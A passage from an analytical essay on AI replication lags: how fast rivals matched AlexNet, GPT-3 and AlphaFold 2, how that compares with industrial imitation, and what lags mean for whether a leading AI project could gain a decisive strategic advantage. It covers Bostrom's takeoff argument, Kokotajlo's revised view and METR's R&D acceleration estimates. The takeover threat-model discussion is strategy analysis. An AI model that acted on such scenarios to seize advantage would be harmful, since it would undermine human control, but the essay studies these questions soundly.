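| GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 months | 1 or 2 | About 10 models | Well-funded companies and their partners | Compute |
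| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4–9 months | Probably 4 or more | No reliable count | Companies with strong language models | A strong base model |

The counts are approximate. The AlexNet counts come mainly from the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet contests, and the GPT-3 counts include models that used a similar amount of training compute but that nobody tested directly against GPT-3. The counts also depend on how each model is dated. Rethink Priorities dates DeepMind's Gopher from the end of its training. If we use its publication date instead, Naver's HyperCLOVA is the only candidate left in GPT-3's 12-month column.

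The time a first rival took to match a system hardly changed with the amount of computing needed to train it. GPT-3 took over 10,000 times as many chip-days to train as AlexNet, on much faster chips, yet a rival matched each of them in about seven months or less. The range of followers, however, was much narrower for GPT-3. One person who matched AlexNet in the first 14 months worked alone, while every known follower of GPT-3 in its first two years had millions of dollars to spend or a partner that did.

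### The first follower shows what the best-equipped rival had

The first-follower lag is the shortest lag in the whole field, so it describes a single rival, usually one of the richest. Suppose there are 100 laboratories, and each independently has a 5% chance of already holding the hardware, data and software that a new method needs. The chance that at least one of them has everything is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

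Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of having the resources to copy a result quickly. The chance that at least one has them is about 99%. If each laboratory has a 50% chance instead, that figure is practically 100%. A quick first copy is therefore almost equally likely whether the resources are rare or common. A count of followers distinguishes the two cases easily, because we would expect 5 laboratories to have the resources in one and 50 in the other. Real laboratories' chances are not independent, because a shortage of chips would affect many of them at once. Even so, one fast follower is poor evidence about whether the other 99 laboratories have the resources.

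A count of the groups that matched a system is most useful when we also know how many tried. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, 16 teams trained networks like AlexNet and nine matched it. Nobody has a similar count of attempts for GPT-3, because companies rarely announce that they tried to build a model and failed.

The follower with the fewest resources is also informative, since the method cannot have required more than that follower had. Andrew Howard's success with AlexNet, the Taiwanese university team's with Go and AI21 Labs' with a model like GPT-3 are better evidence of how widely resources were shared than another large company's success would be.

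### Only one part of a lag measures access

A lag that ends with publication includes the time spent publishing, as well as the time spent deciding to try, obtaining resources, engineering (including hiring) and training. Only the time spent obtaining resources directly measures a group's access to the resource stock. Outsiders rarely know how long that took, but they can sometimes work out a limit:

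time obtaining resources ≤ lag − training time − publication delay

Gopher came out about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had finished training it 12 months before its release, and the training took 920 hours, or 1.3 months. That leaves less than six months to decide to build it, obtain resources and do the engineering. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, so it probably needed very few additional resources.

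The same calculation is much less helpful for Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after GPT-3. Training took two of those months, and about four more passed before publication. Meta could have spent up to 17 months obtaining chips, or it could have had them all along and started late.

Two invented groups show how much this matters. Each matches a leader after exactly 12 months:

| Part of the lag | Group A | Group B |
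|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | 1 month | 8 months |
| Obtaining resources | 7 months | 0 months |
| Engineering | 2 months | 2 months |
| Training | 1 month | 1 month |
| Publishing | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 12 months | 12 months |

Group A wanted to copy the method almost at once but had to order chips. Group B already had the chips but was not convinced for eight months that it should copy the method. If both had decided on the first day, A would have needed 11 months and B only four. Someone who knew only the two totals would conclude that the groups were equally well equipped, although only B had the resources when the leader published.

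A shortage of chips can also lengthen the training run. A group with a few chips may start immediately and train for months instead of waiting to buy more. EleutherAI would have needed about 14 months to train a model of GPT-3's size on its 96 donated GPUs. In such cases, it makes sense to count the training time beyond a normal run as part of the time spent obtaining resources.

### Followers gain resources, or the method comes to need less

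Followers can catch up by acquiring the resources a method requires, as BigScience did when French agencies gave it time on a supercomputer. They can also catch up when the method comes to require fewer resources, as when KataGo matched Facebook's Go program with about a fiftieth of the computation.

Comparing the follower's compute with the leader's helps to show whether the follower had similar resources or needed fewer. DeepMind used about 1.6 times as much compute for Gopher as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so it must have had plenty of compute. Zeiler and Fergus trained their five networks for about as many chip-days as the five networks that produced AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, on the same type of gaming card. When a follower uses far less compute than the leader, its success is weak evidence of how many groups could have copied the original method.

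Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse how falling costs bring more groups into range. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets everyone get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

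They illustrate this with three kinds of investor. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary one spends a moderate amount without trying to lead, and an individual or small academic group spends very little. All three keep their spending constant and benefit equally from each improvement in efficiency. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the secondary investor, and eventually the individual. By then the other two can train models far beyond X.

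Some of the figures they cite allow a rough calculation of the delays. AI chips have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these trends cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or roughly 160 over four years. That agrees fairly well with the fall they cite in the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

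If a follower's budget never changes, its lag is

lag in years = log(leader's cost / follower's budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose the leader spends $10 million and costs fall 3.6-fold a year. A group with $1 million catches up after about 22 months, and a person with $10,000 after about five and a half years, even though neither has gained any resources. These lags depend heavily on the rate, which is very uncertain for language models. Estimates of the yearly saving from better methods alone range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, which would put the $1 million group's lag between 7 and 25 months.

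When many groups copy something only after several years, the access effect may therefore be the whole explanation, and we can't infer from their success what resources they had at the start. The access effect cannot explain AlexNet's early followers. Better methods eventually cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of about 44, but that took until 2019, so the teams of 2013 needed roughly as much compute as AlexNet had used.

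Small groups probably wait longer than the model implies. Pilz and colleagues point out that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, which also design their own chips and keep some of their best methods secret. Academic groups cannot use those secret methods to save money.

### Slow copying can have other causes

A long lag or a short list of followers does not prove that resources were scarce.

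Some rivals are slow to match an advance because they see no reason to try, which probably explains Google's delay with PaLM better than a lack of hardware does. Earlier projects of a similar size, such as Google's chatbot Meena, are good evidence of a rival's resources because they show what it could do before it had any reason to copy the advance. Budgets and project start dates would be better evidence, but companies seldom disclose them.

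Secrecy creates a different delay, because rivals have to rediscover what the leader does not publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Recent lags probably include more time spent on rediscovery than AlexNet's did, so a follower that catches up as quickly today as one did in 2013 may have been better prepared than the earlier follower.

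OpenAI published most of GPT-3's design, but for two years only well-funded groups matched it. This suggests that the obstacle was access to chips rather than secrecy. Publishing a design should soon lead to many copies if secrecy was holding other groups back, but it should make much less difference if they lack chips.

Tacit knowledge is harder to rule out. The best check is to compare groups with similar hardware and data. In the 2013 contest, seven teams had the hardware and data to train a network like AlexNet and still fell short. It would also help to know whether a follower succeeded only after hiring people from the leader. If skilled engineers count as a resource, slow copying still shows that few groups had everything the method needed, but it doesn't show that they lacked chips, data or software.

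Leaders also keep improving their systems, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, so a follower that has matched last year's system seems to have failed if we compare it with this year's. We can avoid this by choosing one version of the leader's system as the target and keeping a test that anyone can run, as ImageNet's organisers did.

Finally, companies may match a system without telling anyone, as DeepMind did at first with Gopher. Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, may have had a comparable model by mid-2021. Later disclosures can therefore only add followers or show that known ones caught up earlier.

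All five problems make resources look scarcer than they were. They seriously weaken slow copying as evidence that resources were scarce, but they barely weaken fast, widespread copying as evidence that resources were plentiful. Neither secrecy nor a lack of interest can explain why about eight groups matched AlexNet in little more than a year.

### Fast copying can reflect new spending

A rich company can read a paper, buy or rent thousands of chips, and finish its own version within months. Its short lag would show that it had money and a supplier, but not that it already had the chips when the paper came out.

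This problem has probably become more serious as the industry has grown. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, if a follower matches a result seven months after the leader published it, half the capacity then in use was added during those seven months. Even a follower with a very short lag may now have bought many of its chips for the purpose.

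The essay also counts chip factories as part of the overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and they could quickly switch to designs better suited to AI. This definition is broader than a resource stock, because nobody can train a model on a factory's spare capacity until the factory has made the chips.

Purchase dates would show whether developers already had the hardware they used to match a result or acquired it afterwards. Tencent trained PhoenixGo on servers it already had. Meta trained OPT on A100 GPUs, which Nvidia launched in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, so Meta must have bought or rented them after that. It might well have done so even if GPT-3 had never existed.

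We need to know what existed beforehand to tell whether an advance drew on an overhang, but price matters more if we only want to know how many groups could copy it. A vision researcher without a gaming card in October 2012 could simply buy one, so it makes little difference whether we say that person "had" the hardware, whereas a researcher without a thousand data-centre GPUs in May 2020 could not easily buy them.

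### AlphaFold 2: public data, but not ready to use

AlphaFold 2 is a useful test of whether lags show how widely resources were shared, because its raw data were public and it needed only about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. If data and compute were the main requirements, other groups should have matched it quickly.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a round of a contest held every two years in which programs predict protein structures that the organisers have not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that DeepMind trained the model on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, using 128 TPU cores for about 11 days.

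DeepMind outlined its approach at the CASP14 conference but did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021. By then, a team led from the University of Washington had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the team took from the conference. One was to use attention, the mechanism in transformers, to relate amino acids that are far apart in the chain. Another was to use the error in the final three-dimensional shape to adjust every part of the network during training.

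The team tried many ways of combining these ideas, and the best design passes information back and forth between three descriptions of the protein: its sequence, a map of the distances between its amino acids, and their coordinates in space. As the team understood it, AlphaFold 2 worked out the coordinates only after it had finished with the other two.

RoseTTAFold entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, less than six months after CASP14. In its first five weeks it beat every other prediction server on 69 medium and hard proteins. Researchers also had X-ray data for four proteins whose structures they could not work out using known structures as a guide, and RoseTTAFold's predictions were accurate enough to solve all four.

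RoseTTAFold scored about ten points lower than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins, although UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* said its team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance.

Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware was one reason for the gap, because limited memory restricted the size of the networks they could explore. They had to train on pieces of large proteins totalling 260 amino acids. But DeepMind also began with pieces of 256 and moved to 384 only for the last stage, so their length probably explains little of the gap.

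DeepMind also used far more computing for some of its predictions, and reported running several GPUs for days on a single protein. For a protein of moderate size, RoseTTAFold needed about an hour and a half to search for related proteins and then about ten minutes on one gaming GPU. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how the two teams ran their programs.

The group that built RoseTTAFold, the first follower, was also far from typical. It had come second at CASP14, and according to Epoch AI it trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs, or about 1,800 chip-days. Its success shows only that the best-prepared academic team could get close to AlphaFold 2.

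Others took much longer to close the remaining gap, even after DeepMind had published its paper and released the program. The release let people run AlphaFold 2, but *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) notes that it did not include the training code. The OpenFold project produced the first public version that others could train.

DeepMind also did not release the multiple sequence alignments it had prepared for AlphaFold 2's training proteins. An alignment lists related proteins in rows, with corresponding amino acids in the same column. Positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein, so AlphaFold 2 uses alignments as clues to a protein's shape.

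Anyone could download the raw sequences and the software for aligning them, but making one good alignment can take several hours. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the collection and extended it to more than 16 million alignments. This took over four million hours of computation, or about five and a half months on 1,000 machines running continuously. The team first released the data in June 2022, about 18 months after CASP14.

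They used the data to train OpenFold on 44 A100 GPUs and tested it on 90 structures from the next CASP. OpenFold scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper with this comparison came out in August 2023, so it took at most about 32 months from CASP14 to match AlphaFold 2 closely.

OpenFold also had help that DeepMind had not had. It trained on structures released up to December 2021, while DeepMind had stopped at April 2018. Because training everything from scratch would have cost too much, Ahdritz and colleagues also used DeepMind's trained parameters to predict about 270,000 more structures and added them to the training data, so OpenFold was partly distilled from DeepMind's model.

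Another of their results may help explain why a near miss came so much sooner than a match. The program reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of its training time. A group with modest hardware could reach most of that accuracy quickly and still need far more computing to reach the rest.

Later engineers shortened AlphaFold's training without making it much cheaper. *FastFold (2022)* reports cutting it from 11 days to 67 hours by using up to 512 GPUs, but the cost fell by only 20%. Zhu and colleagues cut the first stage from seven days to 10 hours on 2,080 newer GPUs, which is still about 870 chip-days on much faster chips than DeepMind's. These improvements helped groups with many chips more than those with few.

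AlphaFold 2 supports the inference only if ready-to-use data count as a resource. The raw data were public and the computing needs were moderate, so an excellent academic team came close in six months, as the inference predicts. But outsiders had to repeat an expensive data-preparation step before they could train the same system. They also had little reason to do so after DeepMind's release, because biologists could run the original for free. The small number of retrained versions is therefore weak evidence about how many groups could have made one.

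### How quickly rivals copied industrial products

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed American companies and found that copying was slower in many older industries. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating companies estimated what imitation would take for the other 14.

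On average, imitators needed 65% of the innovator's spending and 70% of its time, though both varied widely across products. For about half the products, the imitator either needed less than 40% of the innovator's time or took longer than the innovator. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

Mansfield measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research to its product launch, which excludes the time the imitator spent deciding whether to imitate. Replication lags in AI usually include that time, yet the first follower still mostly took about a year or less. The comparison is loose because a company selling a new drug or machine also has to build a factory and find customers, while the AI groups only had to train a program.

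AI followers also got information sooner than industrial rivals usually did, because the makers of AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 published most of the details of how their systems worked. In a separate survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. AlexNet's followers matched it in roughly the time an industrial rival needed to find out how a product worked.

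Publication appears to speed the spread of ideas in other fields too. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for scientific findings and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. These delays are not replication lags, however, because citing an idea is much easier than rebuilding a system.

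In Mansfield's industrial data, copying cost an average of 65% as much as the original work. Rethink Priorities' central estimates imply that Meta's whole OPT project cost about an eighth as much as OpenAI's work on GPT-3, but much of that saving came from waiting two years. DeepMind, which did not wait, saved no compute on its final training run.

For about one in seven of the products, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Often this was because the innovator's years of related work had given it know-how that its patents did not disclose. Minigo's team, trying to match AlphaGo Zero, similarly spent months and millions of games on problems that DeepMind had already solved.

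Mansfield also summarises research on how quickly companies adopt new techniques, which comes closer to measuring how widely a technique spreads. In the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to start using an important new technique. Almost every team in the ImageNet contest had switched to convolutional networks within two years of AlexNet.

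Economists found that how quickly firms adopted a technique depended on how profitable it was, how large an investment it required, and the number and size of the firms. They could separate these influences because they had data on many techniques and companies. The same approach could, in principle, distinguish a lack of motive from a lack of resources in AI, but it would need data on many more than five advances, with reliable figures for what each follower spent and when it began.

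## How long a leader stays ahead when others can copy

If rivals need seven months to match a laboratory's advance, the laboratory has it to itself for that long. This lead is worth little if AI is improving slowly, but if AI is improving very quickly, the leader could end those months far ahead of everyone else. The time rivals take to copy an advance therefore matters to an older debate about whether one group could use advanced AI to dominate the rest of the world.

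### Bostrom's comparison with the arms and space races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to go from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He calls this transition the "takeoff". His answer depends mainly on whether the takeoff is shorter than the first project's lead over the second.

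To see how long technological leads usually last, Bostrom looked up when countries first acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap, by Bostrom's estimate | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
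| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

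The 36 months given for the fusion bomb don't match the dates beside them. Bostrom was probably counting to the more advanced two-stage bomb that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955.

The second country took between one month and five years, but the third took between five and 42 years. As with GPT-3, a fast first follower did not mean that many others were close behind.

Bostrom concludes that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, two projects are very unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasts years or decades, several projects probably will. If its length is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

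Even if two takeoffs overlap, the first project may win. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year and a leader that starts six months before its rival. For the first nine months, people make most of the improvements to the AI. The AI then reaches a "crossover point", after which it mostly improves itself, and becomes superintelligent three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

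*Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide by Katja Grace (2014), includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be worth only about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. One reader objected that a project might need to overpower only the world's main armies, not its whole economy.

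### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, in a process like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that picture for the sake of argument, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned roughly as follows:

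1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. For instance, iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years should have the same effect.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length today.
4. A leading AI project could keep its lead for several years by hoarding its own discoveries while using everything that others publish.

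By this arithmetic, a seven-month lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution if progress were about 51 times as fast as it was then. For a four-month lead to be equivalent, progress would have to be 90 times as fast.

Christiano replied that AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software, which a project has to buy from the rest of the economy. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, buys less and falls behind those that trade. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

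Other readers doubted the historical comparison. One argued that the German army of 1939, transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel before it could conquer Europe. Another noted that the 30-year figure came from large countries. An AI project with a budget of a billion dollars a year was only about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world economy.

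### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the fourth step and called it a "big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time, and none of his critics had noticed.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project learns 10 new ideas a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If each project instead learns 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. It would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

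Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. Published research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time between the cars shrinks greatly.

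During a tenfold speed-up, a leader that depends mostly on public research would therefore find staying three years ahead almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are common. He also thinks that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. So whether a leader gains a decisive advantage depends largely on how much of its progress comes from its own secret work.

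### Gap, rate and lag

The relation between the two kinds of lead is simple:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

If the leader gains one point a month on some test and its rival is four months behind, the gap is four points. If the leader gains two points a month, the same delay produces a gap of eight points.

But a change in the rate may also change the lag. Suppose the leader and its rival both gain one point a month, with the rival four months behind, and the leader's pace then doubles. After a year, the result depends on when the rival speeds up:

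| When the rival's pace doubles | Gap after a year | How long ago the leader was at the rival's level | How long the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 4 points | 2 months | 2 months |
| Four months later | 8 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Never | 16 points | 8 months | 16 months |

When a leader speeds up, a rival speeds up on the same day if the cause is something both can use at once, such as a published method or cheaper chips. If the rival has to copy the leader's new method first, it speeds up four months later. It may never speed up if the cause is something it can't get.

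The same delay also leaves a rival further behind when the takeoff is shorter. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. If progress were steady, a rival four months behind would have AI that could do 91% of jobs when the leader reached 100%. If the transition took one year, the rival would be at 73%. Bostrom's example suggests that the rival would be even further behind if progress sped up towards the end.

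### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, had access to Anthropic's internal data on benchmark results, computing and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

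If the lag stays the same, the capability gap grows in proportion:

| Lag | Size of the gap, in months of progress at the earlier pace, if progress is 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 months | 9 | 14 | 21 |
| 14 months | 18 | 28 | 42 |

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is a gap of about 10 points, compared with 5 at the earlier pace.

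METR also tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months before. At the new pace, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, up from about 1.5 times at the old pace.

METR's assessment is less certain than these calculations make it look. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. Different ways of analysing the index give rates of progress from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Dprkay thinks the data also fit a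 single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference other than Anthropic pulling away from everyone else. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

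### Cheaper training also moves the leader forward

The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe can keep a leader ahead while followers catch up with its old models. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on training, a follower spends $1 million, and better chips and methods cut the cost of a given result 3.6-fold a year. The follower can match the leader's first model after about 3.6 years. By then the leader's $100 million buys the equivalent of 100 times as much computing as it did at the start, so the leader still has a hundredfold advantage. If costs fell 13-fold a year instead, the follower would need only 1.8 years to match the first model, but the leader's advantage would still be a hundredfold.

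Leaders also tend to raise their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers double their investment in training compute every two years. If the leader in this example did so but the follower did not, the leader's advantage would grow to about 350-fold in 3.6 years.

A lead matters less when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs could already recognise more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and followers can catch up. But a small advantage can matter a lot in direct competition. For example, a trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

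For anyone preparing for a dangerous capability, how long others take to catch up matters more than how much better the leader's models are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers use that time to build defences, such as tools that find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If others take four months to catch up, defenders have about four months to prepare, however fast AI is improving.

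### Why leads might lengthen

The leading companies have more money for computing, and their advantage may reinforce itself because they can spend their growing revenue on more chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated in spring 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars it takes to develop a cutting-edge model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. American export controls also make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the same hardware, even if they have the money.

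Leaders can also use their best models before anyone else. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers could write software with Mythos, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. This head start matters more as AI does more of the research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, and Lorica reports that METR is confident the speed-up isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

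If the best model speeds up research and only its owner can use it, a rival with a weaker model cannot speed up at the same time. The effect could become much larger. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If four months brought as much progress as two years did before, a rival four months behind would be two years behind at the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

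### Why leads might shrink

The same companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, which makes secrecy harder. This is a modern version of Christiano's point about trade. As Wei Dai pointed out, a company can sell a service without publishing its method, but rivals can train their own models on the service's answers, a technique called distillation. A company that keeps its best model to itself avoids this but gives up the revenue from selling access to it.

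Methods also spread when staff change employers. Someone who joins a rival can tell it which approach worked, so the rival doesn't have to test the ones that failed. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and release trained models, so a leader that keeps its own work secret may still face rivals that share theirs with one another.

Theft could shorten a lag even more. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI laboratories assume China has probably already penetrated their companies. A thief with enough chips to run a stolen model would match the leader on the day of the theft. To keep up after that, it would have to steal again or do research as fast as the leader, and the stolen copy would go out of date twice as quickly if the pace of progress doubled.

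So far, rivals seem to have sped up some time after the leaders did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which DeepSeek and others copied within months. Open models have been several months behind closed ones since 2024, with no clear change in the lag, so faster progress has probably widened the gap in ability.

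The gap between the leading companies may be much smaller. In spring 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call and expected the two to keep overtaking each other. Automated research could leave most other developers far behind without giving either company a long lead over the other.
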